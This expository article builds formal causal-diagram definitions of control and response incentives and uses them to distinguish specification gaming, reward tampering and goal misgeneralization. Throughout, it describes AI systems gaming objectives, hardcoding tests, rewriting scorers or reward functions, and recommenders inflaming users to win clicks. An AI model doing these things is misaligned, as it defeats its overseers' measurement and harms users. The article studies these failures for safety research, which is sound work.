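# Control and response incentives as formal definitions of specification gaming and reward tampering

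## Causal influence diagrams and the three failures to be told apart

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. The nodes are variables that represent the agent's choice, the score it is trying to raise, and whatever in the world connects the two. The arrows show which variables influence which. AI safety researchers draw these diagrams for systems that maximise a numerical reward, because the diagram alone is enough to answer some questions about what a system stands to gain. Roughly, a variable has a control incentive if the system gains by influencing it, and a response incentive if the system must react to it to do as well as possible.

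Control incentives and response incentives have exact definitions, but most of the failures that worry safety researchers do not. People explain specification gaming and reward tampering through examples and words such as "unintended" and "inappropriate". The incentives could be used to define these failures more exactly, for example by defining reward tampering in terms of a control incentive on the code that computes the reward. Whether that works depends on what the failures are and how they differ from a third, goal misgeneralization, which can produce similar behavior.

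### The three failures

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems surprising the people who built them, retells the best-known case of specification gaming, which comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, and used the game's own score as that reward. They assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The scoring code worked as written. Specification gaming means scoring well on the objective as written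 without achieving what the designer intended, while the scoring process stays intact.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward, and expressly excludes gaming. The process includes the code that computes the reward, the data that code receives about the world, and any channel through which users correct it. Everitt and colleagues thought at the time that agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. Of their four examples of tampering with a reward function, the only one they mark as fully real involves rats with electrodes in the pleasure centre of the brain.

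*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in under one percent of trials, but neither retraining the models on honest behaviour nor training them to be harmless fully eliminated it. The review adds that the training sequence was artificial and may have no natural counterpart. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such models can tamper with their reward function, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training would lead them to do so.

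*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines goal misgeneralization as competent pursuit of an unintended goal on inputs unlike those in training. It involves neither a bad objective nor a compromised scorer. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the usual demonstration, a maze in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When researchers moved it, the agent still navigated the maze competently, but it went to the corner and ignored the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a test of whether the agent keeps its skill in a similar task with a mouse. Researchers scored the trained mouse by a rule they had never used in training, one point for first reaching the corner, and the results suggested that it had kept enough skill to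 pursue the corner.

Training can leave an agent's goal undetermined even when every reward is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. The agent may learn to report whether the code is correct, or it may just as easily learn to report what a human engineer would say. Both behaviours are optimal on the training examples, and they give different answers only on code written to fool the engineer.

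### What a definition has to get right

A useful formal definition lets honest work through, distinguishes the failures from one another, and catches every case, including those that look nothing like a boat in a lagoon. Letting honest work through is difficult. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, includes instructions for judging whether an agent has cheated on a software repair task. One command lists a code repository's whole history. Using it to read old changes is normal debugging, but using it to read the future change that fixed the bug reveals the answer. According to the instructions, this command is the most common source of false alarms. A definition based on the outward form of an action will therefore flag honest work, so the definition has to consider where the information came from and how it reached the score.

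The same instructions use "reward hacking" for raising the score without solving the problem, getting the answer through a channel that was meant to stay hidden, and subverting the measurement. The term is adequate for throwing out a suspicious run, but too broad for deciding what to repair. The designer has to rewrite the objective if an agent games it, and protect the scorer if an agent tampers with it. Neither repair helps in the cheese maze, where the reward was right and nobody touched it, so the designer has to look at what the training mazes failed to distinguish.

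Sorting cases by how they were repaired does not give a definition either, because the same behaviour can be repaired in more than one way. Dharna and colleagues split reward hacking into flawed rewards and badly constrained environments, and they concede that the border is fuzzy. In one of their cases, agents learning to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II discovered that if they walked off the edge of the area in which they had control, the game's built-in AI took over and fought rather well for them. The researchers fixed this by changing how the boundary worked, so Dharna and colleagues classify it as a weakness of the environment. They say that if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for walking off, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

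Another of their cases could count as either gaming or tampering. A robot hand was being trained to grasp objects, and people judged its success from video. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping. Dharna and colleagues classify this as exploiting the reward. But Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering when an agent inappropriately influences the information that the reward function receives about the world, which the hand arguably did by blocking the camera. Two sensible schemes seem to classify the same behavior differently, which is a fair argument for asking whether a more exact one is available.

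### From decision analysis to models of agents

Ronald Howard and others first developed influence diagrams in decision analysis, to help people make better choices. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the basic parts with a machine learning system that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The recommendation is a decision node, usually drawn as a square. The user's fitness is a utility node, the quantity the system is meant to raise. The user's physical activity and the step count on a fitness tracker are ordinary variables, drawn as circles. The best recommendation depends on physical activity, but the system cannot observe it and has to rely on the step count.

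An arrow from the step count into the decision represents this. Such an arrow is called an information link, is often drawn dashed, and means that the value is available when the agent chooses. Every other arrow means causal influence. When the agent chooses, it knows only the variables with arrows into the decision D, written Pa(D) for "parents of D", and these do not include physical activity.

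Carey (2024) explains in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that a diagram of this older kind gives the consequences of the agent's own choices, but does not determine what would happen if someone intervened to change another variable. Answering that question requires the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose basic object is the structural causal model. In this model, each variable has a function that computes it from its parents in the graph and its own source of randomness, called an exogenous variable. The values of all the exogenous variables together are written ε. All the randomness is in ε, so once its value is set, the functions determine every other variable.

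An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. Y_x denotes the value that another variable Y then takes. Intervening on X can affect only variables downstream of it, whereas observing that X equals x can also change the probabilities of variables upstream. Carey illustrates this with a sprinkler that works half the time and a lawn. The grass is healthy with probability 0.9 when the sprinkler works and 0.1 when it does not. Someone who sees healthy grass should therefore put the chance that the sprinkler works at 0.9. Someone who lays healthy turf learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the chance stays at 0.5.

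Probabilities are enough to describe the effects of interventions, but functions are needed because two models can agree about every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. For example, in one model of 100 lawns, 90 thrive only if watered and 10 thrive only if left dry. In a second model, 80 thrive only if watered, 10 thrive either way, and 10 die either way. In both models, 90 percent of watered lawns and 10 percent of dry lawns are healthy, so no experiment with the sprinkler can distinguish them. But if a lawn was watered and is healthy, the first model implies that it would not have been healthy dry, while the second implies a one in nine chance that it would have been.

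The definition of a control incentive depends on this sort of counterfactual because it compares the reward the agent gets with the reward it would have got if its action had taken effect through only one route. Critics object that when such a question combines incompatible interventions, no experiment could check the answer, even in principle. The objection has some force for lawns and medicine. It has less for an AI system whose scoring code can be read, though the agent's environment usually also includes people, whose behavior can't be checked by reading code.

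Philip Dawid combined the two traditions in 2002. His "functional influence diagram" has a function for every variable except the decision, whose function the agent supplies. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) uses the now-standard name, structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"). Decision analysts had used the diagrams to advise a decision-maker. From 2019, Tom Everitt and his co-authors, many of them at DeepMind, used them to predict what a machine learning system would do, given the objective its designers had trained it on. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) brought the earlier preprints together, and its definitions are the ones in general use.

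Under those definitions, a causal influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes are decisions, utilities and other variables, and no arrow leaves a utility node. A structural causal influence model, "the model" for short, adds the functions for everything but the decision, plus the probabilities for ε. A policy, written π, is a rule that takes the values of Pa(D), and if needed a private coin flip, and returns a decision. Adding a policy supplies the missing decision function and turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, which determines E_π[U], the expected sum of the utility nodes under π. An optimal policy maximizes this expectation. There may be several optimal policies, and the incentive definitions concern what all of them have in common.

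A causal influence diagram records only which variables may depend directly on which others, while a model also specifies the functions that relate them. A missing arrow rules out a direct dependence in every model with that diagram, but an arrow that is present only permits one, because the function for the variable it points to may ignore that input. By convention, then, a diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one model with that diagram *has* it.

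### The coding agent

In a small invented example, a designer wants a program that works. An agent can write code and run commands, and an automatic scorer runs tests and assigns a reward. The decision D has four options: idle, work on the program honestly, special-case the tests (write code that returns the expected answers for the test inputs and does nothing else useful), or rewrite the scorer. T is 1 if the program works, P is 1 if the tests pass, and S is 1 if the agent has rewritten the scorer's code; each is 0 otherwise. R is the reward and the only utility node.

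The arrows run from D to T, P and S, from T to P, and from P and S to R. The functions are as follows.

- T is 1 if the agent works and the exogenous variable for T comes up favourable, which has probability 0.8. Otherwise T is 0.
- P is 1 if the agent special-cases the tests. Otherwise P equals T.
- S is 1 if the agent rewrites the scorer. Otherwise S is 0.
- R is 2 whenever S is 1. Otherwise R equals P.

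| Action D | T: program works | P: tests pass | S: scorer rewritten | Expected R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work | 1 with probability 0.8 | same as T | 0 | 0.8 |
| Special-case the tests | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rewrite the scorer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The numbers in this example are invented, but the setup is realistic. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting this behaviour, gives coding agents a problem statement, a solution file, a file of test cases and a test script, all of which they can edit. It lists hardcoding the tests and editing the testing files among the ways to cheat. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) likewise distinguishes code that branches on visible test inputs from changes to the tests or expected outputs. In the example, special-casing the tests represents specification gaming, because the scorer runs as written but the program is useless, while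 rewriting the scorer represents reward tampering.

T, which is what the designer cares about, has no arrow to R and affects it only through the tests, while D has an arrow into P that bypasses T. Even a programmer with a success probability of 1 would get only the same reward as special-casing and half the reward of rewriting the scorer. The diagram has no information links because the agent observes nothing before it acts, so a policy is either a single action or a probability distribution over several.

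Each arrow represents a fact about how the system is built, so a different system would have different arrows. The scoring system in *FrogNano* discards the agent's changes to test files and adds hidden tests. Edits to a file that the hidden tests replace cannot change the score, so a diagram of that system has no path from those edits to the reward, but it still has one from edits to other test files, which can change the score.

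Modeling the whole session as one decision is a simplification, since a real agent takes hundreds of steps. Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out that a single decision is enough to model supervised learning or the choice of an entire policy, and D is best read as the choice of a plan. According to a later post on incentives by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, with a single decision we can no longer tell which step an incentive belongs to.

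The table has no row for goal misgeneralization, and it is not obvious what such a row would contain. Each row pairs an action with the reward it earns. The mouse that runs to the empty corner also takes an action and earns a reward of zero, but its failure is that it was pursuing something other than R.

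## Control incentives: definition, diagram test and proof

An agent that pursues the reward in its diagram may have reasons to influence other variables. Decision analysts had a partial measure of those reasons, called the value of control, long before anyone applied it to AI. A variable has positive value of control if the decision-maker could do better by setting it. In Carey's example, a player earns one point for guessing how a fair coin has landed, without looking. Guessing earns half a point on average. A player who could place the coin would put it heads up, guess heads and earn the full point, so the value of control over the coin is 0.5.

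In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues state the idea for causal influence diagrams. Besides its policy π, the agent gets to choose a new function g^X for the variable X, which may use only the inputs that the old function had. X has positive value of control if

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g^X} E_π[U_{g^X}],

where U_{g^X} is the sum of the utility nodes after the replacement.

The inequality does not require the agent to have any influence over X. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program. The program would win if its opponent resigned immediately, so the resignation has value of control even when no move by the program could cause it. The 2019 preprint by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues had called positive value of control an "intervention incentive", and Carey and colleagues objected that this concept overstates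 the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour.

The same happens with the coding agent if its only options are to idle or to work on the program honestly. Working is then its best option, with an expected reward of 0.8. Letting it set T (the program works) or P (the tests pass) directly would raise that to 1, and letting it set S (the scorer has been rewritten) would raise it to 2. All three variables have positive value of control, including S, which neither idling nor working affects.

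The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses posts for a social media user and earns its reward from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and the influenced opinions. The user's original opinions also shape the influenced opinions, and the system uses a model of the original opinions to choose posts. Every variable apart from the decision has a path of arrows to the clicks, so the diagram admits positive value of control for all of them, including the original opinions, which were settled before the system chose.

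### The nested counterfactual

A better concept has to combine what is useful to the agent with what the agent can influence. In the subscript notation for interventions, X_d is X under the decision d, and U_x is the utility with X held at x. Substituting X_d for x gives the *nested counterfactual* U_{X_d}, which is the utility that would result if the decision d affected utility only through X.

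Carey and colleagues explain this with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online affects how many students attend, and it also affects their test results directly, because they can rewatch the lecture. Suppose the lecture stays offline. One can still ask what the test results would be if attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online, but students had no recording to watch. Neither of the lecturer's choices produces this combination, but the functions in the model determine the result.

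To calculate U_{X_d}, we first fix the values ε of all the exogenous variables, so that chance events are the same throughout. We then set the agent's decision to d and note the value x that X takes. Finally, we restore the decision the agent's policy actually makes, hold X at x, and recompute everything downstream of X. In symbols, U_{X_d}(ε) = U_x(ε), where x = X_d(ε). Averaging over ε gives an expected utility to compare with the policy's actual expected utility. In causal analysis, the difference between the two is called the natural indirect effect of the decision through X.

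### The definition

A *decision context*, written pa^D, is a set of values for the variables that the agent observes before it chooses. Everitt and colleagues define a control incentive on X in the context pa^D as follows: for all optimal policies π*,

E_{π*}[U_{X_d} | pa^D] ≠ E_{π*}[U | pa^D].

They call it an "instrumental" control incentive because influencing X is a means to utility.

This wording never introduces the d in the formula, but the 2020 preprint does. It says that X has a control incentive if, for every optimal policy, there exist a context with positive probability and an alternative decision d for which the two sides differ. This means d can depend on the policy, which occasionally matters. Suppose a decision has two options, a and b, X copies the decision, and the agent earns 1 if X and the decision agree and 0 otherwise. Both options are optimal. If the policy is always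 to choose a, setting X to the value it would have under b reduces the reward to 0, and the same happens with a and b swapped. No single d works for both policies, so X would have no control incentive if d had to be fixed in advance. The 2020 version is therefore safer to apply.

The coding agent that can only idle or work is an easy first case. It observes nothing, so there is only one context. Its only optimal policy is to work, so the only alternative decision is to idle.

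| Variable X | Value when the agent works | Value had it idled | Expected R when the agent works | Expected R with X set as idling would set it | Control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: program works | 1 with probability 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | Yes |
| P: tests pass | same as T | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | Yes |
| S: scorer rewritten | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |

In the row for T, the agent still works, but T is held at 0. The tests then fail because P equals T, so the reward is 0. In the row for S, the scorer's code is the same whether the agent works or idles, so the reward doesn't change. The agent would still benefit from controlling S, but none of its actions affect S, so the chess program's mistake no longer occurs.

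The definition uses "not equal" rather than "less than", so it also covers influence that lowers the agent's utility. Suppose the reward includes a deduction of 0.1 for computing time whenever the agent works. Working is still optimal, with an expected reward of 0.7 against 0 for idling. If the agent worked but the deduction stayed at 0, its value under idling, the expected reward would be 0.8. This differs from 0.7, so the deduction has a control incentive, even though the agent's only effect on it is a loss accepted in order to pass the tests. A control incentive on a variable therefore means that some of the decision's effect on utility, positive or negative, runs through that variable, and it is only roughly true that the system gains by influencing it.

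The definition also does not distinguish strong incentives from weak ones. If honest work succeeded only once in a hundred attempts, T would still have a control incentive, because 0.01 differs from 0. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that results based on the diagram alone do not help compare the strength of different incentives. The gap between the two expectations would be an obvious measure, but calculating it requires the functions and probabilities as well as the arrows.

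### The diagram test

Often nobody knows the functions, and only the arrows are available. Everitt and colleagues prove that they are enough for a simple test:

**A diagram with one decision D admits a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from D to a utility node that passes through X.**

In the recommender's diagram, arrows lead from the posts to the influenced opinions and on to the clicks, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the influenced opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender may raise its click rate with posts that stir up strong emotions. No arrows lead from the posts to the original opinions or to the system's model of them, so the diagram does not admit a control incentive on either. Value of control was misleading for these two variables. Redesigning the reward can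 remove the path through the influenced opinions, but under the current reward the test cannot exclude manipulation.

The coding agent's diagram has two paths from D to R, one through T and P and the other through S. Because of the path through S, the diagram admits a control incentive on S, even though the model in which the agent can only idle or work does not have one. If the scorer ran on a machine the agent couldn't access, there would be no arrow from D to S, and the diagram would not admit the incentive, whatever the remaining functions were.

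### The proof

The first half of the theorem is that the test is sound, meaning that if it excludes an incentive, no model with that diagram has that incentive.

Suppose there is no directed path from D through X to a utility node. Then either there is no directed path from D to X, or there is none from X to any utility node, because if both paths existed, they would form a directed path from D through X to a utility node.

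If there is no path from D to X, the decision cannot affect X, even indirectly, so X_d(ε) = X(ε) for every decision d and every ε. Setting X to the value it already has changes nothing downstream, so U_{X_d}(ε) = U(ε).

If there is no path from X to a utility node, setting X to any value x leaves every utility node unchanged, so U_x(ε) = U(ε) for every x. This includes the value X would take under decision d, so again U_{X_d}(ε) = U(ε).

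In both cases the two quantities are equal for every ε, so their averages are equal in every context. The argument does not depend on the policy being optimal, so even a badly trained agent cannot affect its utility through X when there is no path through X.

The test is also complete, meaning that whenever a diagram has a path from the decision D through X to a utility node, at least one model with that diagram has a control incentive on X. Everitt and colleagues prove this by building such a model. The variables on the path are Z_0, Z_1, ..., Z_n, where Z_0 is D, Z_n is the utility node and X is one of the variables on the path. Every variable is 0 or 1. Each variable after D on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is always 0.

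Utility in this model equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. Choosing 0 would have made X equal 0. If X is held at 0 while the agent still chooses 1, every later variable, including utility, copies the 0. Expected utility falls from 1 to 0, so X has a control incentive.

For the scorer's code in the coding agent's diagram, the construction makes S copy D and R copy S, with T and P always 0. This is a strange model of a coding agent, since its programs never work and its tests never pass, but a model does not have to be realistic to show that the diagram admits the incentive.

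### Ruling out and failing to rule out

If there is no path through X, a designer can rule out the incentive without measuring anything, but if there is a path, the system may or may not have the incentive. Because the test is complete, any rule that used only the arrows and excluded more incentives would be wrong about at least one model.

Two invented models of the recommender illustrate the gap. In both, the system chooses between calm and inflammatory posts, and inflammatory posts always make the user angry. In the anger model, angry users click with probability 0.6 and calm users with probability 0.3, whatever the post. In the content model, users click on inflammatory posts with probability 0.6 and on calm posts with probability 0.3, whatever their mood. In both models, inflammatory posts are optimal and the user ends up angry.

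If the user sees the inflammatory post but has the mood that a calm post would have left, the chance of a click falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in the anger model and stays at 0.6 in the content model. The user's mood therefore has a control incentive in the anger model but not in the content model. Both models fit the same diagram, and the same behaviour is optimal in both, with the same effect on the user.

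They also produce the same data. Mood always follows the post, so no one could tell the models apart from records of posts, moods and clicks, even if the system tried both kinds of post. Someone would have to change users' moods by some other means and see what happened to the clicks. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to argue that the arrows have to represent real causal influence. Their two diagrams give identical probabilities under every policy, but only one gives the right control incentive. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a later post by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, also reports that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

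Carey wrote in 2024 that nobody had established how often an incentive admitted by a diagram is actually present. He suggests adapting an argument from statistics, which shows that two variables left connected by a graph are statistically dependent in almost every model. A similar result for incentives would be reassuring mathematically, but it might not tell us much about engineered systems, where exact zeros are common. File permissions, for example, either let an agent edit the scorer or they don't.

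The test is therefore most useful to someone who knows what influences what, but not by how much. Everitt and colleagues think that designers of AI systems often know this much, because many of the arrows follow from how they built the agent and its objective. Carey writes that an analyst who knows too little about the causal structure cannot draw the diagram, while one with abundant experimental data may be able to calculate the properties of interest directly. He adds that no fixed diagram is adequate for some situations, because what happens can change which variables influence which others.

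### Ties between optimal policies

The condition has to hold for all optimal policies, so one optimal policy that does not depend on X is enough to remove the incentive. For example, the anger model could include a third option, cat videos, which leave the user calm and get a click with probability 0.6 whatever the user's mood. Cat videos and inflammatory posts would then be equally good. If the policy always showed cat videos, changing the user's mood would not affect clicks, so the mood would no longer have a control incentive.

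But a recommender that always chose inflammatory posts would still be optimal, and it would still get its clicks by making people angry. The incentive disappears only because making people angry is no longer necessary for optimal performance. If cat videos got a click with probability 0.59, inflammatory posts would be the only optimal choice and the incentive would return. Training might easily not be precise enough to distinguish a difference of 0.01, so the absence of an incentive is not very reassuring when it depends on a tie.

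If the diagram had no path through the user's mood, the absence of the incentive would not depend on any such balance. An analyst who rules out an incentive from the arrows alone therefore doesn't need to recheck that conclusion when the numbers change, but may need to if it was based on a particular model.

### Side effects

A control incentive covers only influence that affects utility. Everitt and colleagues note that all optimal policies may affect a variable in a particular way even though it has no control incentive, for instance because no path leads from it to a utility node. In the content model, every optimal policy makes the user angry, but only as a side effect of posting what gets clicks. Carey makes a similar point about recommenders, which could change users' preferences with persuasive videos that the users would have clicked on anyway. He defines a separate concept, the impact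 incentive, to include such effects.

Carey and colleagues warn that an incentive on one variable may lead to the same decisions as an incentive on another. In the content model, the recommender chooses inflammatory posts because the posts themselves are appealing, but it behaves exactly as if it were trying to make people angry. It is formally correct that the recommender has no control incentive on mood, but this doesn't help the user.

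Whether something counts as a side effect can also depend on how the analyst draws the system. Carey credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an example involving Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the reward each action will bring in each state, then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst draws the whole system as one agent that chooses an action to maximise real reward, and the action influences the reward through the next state, the diagram admits a control incentive on the next state.

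Alternatively, the agent can be defined as only the component that picks the action with the highest estimate. Its utility is then the estimate, which depends on the current state and the action. No path runs from the action through the next state to the estimate, so the diagram does not admit an incentive to control the next state, and the influence on that state becomes a side effect. The physical system is the same in both diagrams, and as Carey says, its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward. He regards this sensitivity to the choice of diagram as a problem that needs further research. The test is correct for a given diagram, but someone still has to decide which part of the machine is the agent and what counts as its utility.

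### Redundant causes

Suppose a coding agent's reward is 1 if either of two test suites passes, so that R = max(P1, P2), where P1 and P2 are 1 if the respective suites pass. The agent can take an action that makes both pass or one that makes neither pass. It will choose the first, and it earns its reward only through its influence on the test suites. If P1 is then set to 0, its value under the other action, P2 is still 1 and so is the reward. The same holds with P1 and P2 exchanged, so neither variable has a control incentive.

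In his thesis, Carey extends the definition from single variables to sets. A set W has a control incentive if, under every optimal policy, expected utility changes when all members of W are set at once to the values they would have had under the decision d. Setting P1 and P2 this way makes both of them 0 and the reward 0, so the pair has a control incentive, though neither variable has one alone.

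The diagram test hardly changes. A diagram admits a control incentive on a set if and only if there is a directed path from D to a utility node through at least one member. The proof of soundness has one additional step. Suppose there is no such path. Members that are not downstream of D keep their values, so the analyst can ignore them, and the remaining members have no path to a utility node, so changing them together has no effect. To prove completeness, Carey uses the same chain of copying variables as before and takes the last member of the set on it. The diagram with the two test suites also admits an incentive on P1 and on P2 separately, although neither has one in this particular model. Considering them as a pair makes a difference only when analysing a particular model.

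A set of variables can have a control incentive even if some of them contribute nothing. When the coding agent can only idle or work, the set of T and S has a control incentive because T does. Carey's related definition of intent avoids this by requiring the smallest sufficient set, but his definition of a control incentive does not.

A set of variables can also lack a control incentive when its members each have one. Suppose the utility is A − B + C and all three variables copy a decision that is 0 or 1. The agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. Setting only A to 0 gives 0, and setting only B to 0 gives 2, so each of them has a control incentive. Setting both to 0 gives 1 again, so the pair has none. An analyst with a full model may therefore have to check single variables, pairs and larger combinations separately to learn how a group of variables matters.

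### More than one decision

When an agent makes several decisions, whether one of them has a control incentive can depend on the others. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock that has two dials and the code 9, 9. The agent sets the dials one after the other and earns 1 if the lock opens. If the first dial is at 9, the second decision has a control incentive on the second dial, because turning it to 9 opens the lock. If the first dial is at 8, the second decision has no control incentive, because the lock will stay shut whatever the agent does. Similarly, the last command in a coding session has no control incentive if an earlier one has broken the program beyond repair.

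Carey's solution is to fix a rule for every other decision, which leaves an ordinary model with one decision, and to apply the definition to that. What remains is to say which rules to fix, and he distinguishes four versions of the incentive:

- it is present whatever policy the agent follows
- it is present under every optimal policy
- it is present under at least one optimal policy
- it is present under at least one policy of any kind

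Each version implies the next one in the list. There is a control incentive on the second dial under every optimal policy, but not under every policy. This is because every optimal policy sets the first dial to 9.

The diagram test can still rule incentives out. It treats all other decisions as ordinary variables and checks for a path from the decision being tested through X to a utility node. If there is none, the incentive is absent under every policy, so all four versions fail. The decision about the second dial therefore has no control incentive on the first dial, because no path leads from that decision to the first dial. Carey proves only that the test is sound in this setting. If there is a path, some choice of functions and some policy would produce the incentive, but that policy might be one that no competent agent would follow. An agent's optimal earlier decisions may prevent an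 incentive that the test cannot rule out.

The test becomes less reliable when part of the environment is an agent. Carey expects it to err in both directions. If the agent and a rival always play their best responses to each other's policies, their behaviour is more constrained than that of an arbitrary environment, so a test that took this into account could rule out incentives that the single-agent test has to allow. But if the rival can observe the agent's policy and respond to it, the agent can also influence the rival along a path that has no arrow in the original diagram. An incentive could run along that path even though the single-agent test had excluded it. A developer who watches how a coding agent behaves and revises the software tests in response might be part of such a path. Carey leaves the full analysis of these cases to future work.

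## Response incentives and whether they can identify gaming

A control incentive concerns what an agent's decision changes, but some gaming seems to depend on what the agent notices. For example, a coding agent might write an honest program when the grader is strict and cheat when the grader is lax. A variable has a response incentive if an optimal agent has to react to it. This concept builds on an older question in decision analysis about when a decision-maker can safely ignore something it observes.

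### Observations that an agent can ignore

An observation is *material* if removing its information link lowers the highest expected utility any policy can reach. In the coin-guessing game, a player who sees the coin before guessing scores 1 instead of 0.5, so this observation is material.

Sometimes the arrows alone show that an observation is not material. Carey gives O → D → U as the simplest case. The observation O affects utility only through the decision D, so the same decision is best whatever the value of O.

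Larger diagrams need a general rule, called *d-separation*, for telling from a graph when one variable can carry information about another. Suppose we know the values of a set of variables Z. Information can travel along a path of arrows in either direction unless the path is blocked. Whether it is blocked depends on how the arrows meet at each node on the path.

- **Chain, A → B → C.** Knowing B blocks the path. If rain wets the lawn and the wet lawn muddies the dog, then someone who knows the lawn is wet learns nothing more about the dog from the weather.
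- **Fork, A ← B → C.** Knowing B blocks the path here too. Rain wets both the lawn and the street, but someone who knows it rained learns nothing more about the lawn by looking at the street.
- **Collider, A → B ← C.** The path is blocked unless we know B or something downstream of B. Rain and a randomly timed sprinkler are unrelated, but if the lawn is wet and there was no rain, the sprinkler was probably on.

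Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. The variables are then independent given Z in every model with that graph. If some path is open, they are dependent given Z in at least one such model.

The test for an observation X holds the decision and all the other observations fixed, and asks whether X could still carry information about the utility nodes that the decision can affect, written U^D. X is *non-requisite* if

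X ⊥ U^D | (Pa(D) ∪ {D}) \ {X},

where ⊥ means "is d-separated from" and the backslash means that X itself is left out of the set. Otherwise X is requisite. A diagram with one decision allows an observation to be material if and only if it is requisite.

The "if" half of this result is harder to prove than it looks, because an observation can carry information about utility without affecting which decision is best. Suppose the coding agent can only idle or work, and it sees whether the task is easy. Honest work succeeds with probability 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.7 on hard ones. Knowing the difficulty changes the expected reward, but the agent should work either way, so the observation is not material. To prove the result, Everitt and colleagues had to build a model in which the information changes the best decision. They believe their proof is the first correct one.

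Deleting every information link that comes from a non-requisite observation leaves a diagram called the *minimal reduction*.

### The definition and its diagram test

Materiality applies only to variables the agent observes, but an agent can also react to something it never sees, if that thing affects what it does see. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a response in terms of interventions. A policy *responds* to a variable X if there is some intervention do(X = x) and some setting ε of the exogenous variables for which

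D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε).

A policy responds to X if changing X would change the policy's decision while all chance events stayed the same. Those chance events include the policy's private coin flip, so a policy that merely acts at random does not count as responding. X has a **response incentive** if every optimal policy responds to X.

Carey and colleagues illustrate the idea with their lecturer, who is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The number of graduate students in the class can have a response incentive because it affects attendance and the lecturer knows it. The lecturer also knows how reviewers received their recent paper, but the reviews don't affect the students' results. Illness among the students does affect their results, but the lecturer cannot know about it in advance. Neither the reviews nor the illness has a response incentive, because a variable must both influence what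 the lecturer knows when deciding and be useful for the decision.

The diagram test checks for both:

**A diagram with one decision D admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D.**

The proof that the test is sound takes any optimal policy and alters it to use only the requisite observations. The altered policy always acts as if the non-requisite observations had taken one fixed combination of values. By d-separation, the expected utility of each decision does not depend on those values, so the altered policy is still optimal. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to D, changing X cannot change any observation this policy uses, so the decision stays the same. At least one optimal policy therefore does not respond to X, which rules out a response incentive.

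To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues build a model in which the agent has to use the path. In the simplest case, a hidden coin C is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the decision D is −1, 0 or 1, and utility is C × D. The agent observes W = X × C, where X is normally 1. The optimal policy is D = W, which always matches the coin and earns 1. Setting X to 0 makes W always 0, so the decision is independent of C and the average of C × D is 0. The average was 1 before, so the decision must have changed for at least one value of ε. When the path from the observation to utility runs through colliders, the construction uses a series of coins. The other observations show whether neighbouring coins match, and the agent multiplies all its observations together to recover the coin that utility depends on.

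The theorem shows only that an agent doesn't need to respond to a variable that has no response incentive. The agent may still respond if doing so doesn't lower its expected utility.

### The grade predictor

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades and wants to avoid treating them differently by race or gender. The decision is the predicted grade, and the utility is its accuracy. The predictor observes each applicant's gender and high school. In this example, race influences which high school a student attends, high school influences education, and education influences the actual grade, while gender influences none of these.

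To test whether gender is requisite, we hold the predicted grade and the high school fixed. Holding the predicted grade fixed blocks the path that runs from gender through it to accuracy. Another path runs from gender to the predicted grade, back to the high school, and on through education and the actual grade to accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so holding it fixed opens the path there, but holding the high school fixed blocks it. Gender is therefore non-requisite, and the minimal reduction omits its information link.

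High school is requisite because the path from it through education and the actual grade to accuracy is open. The minimal reduction therefore keeps the link from high school to predicted grade, so it contains the path race → high school → predicted grade. The diagram admits a response incentive on race, which the predictor never observes, but not on gender, which the predictor does observe.

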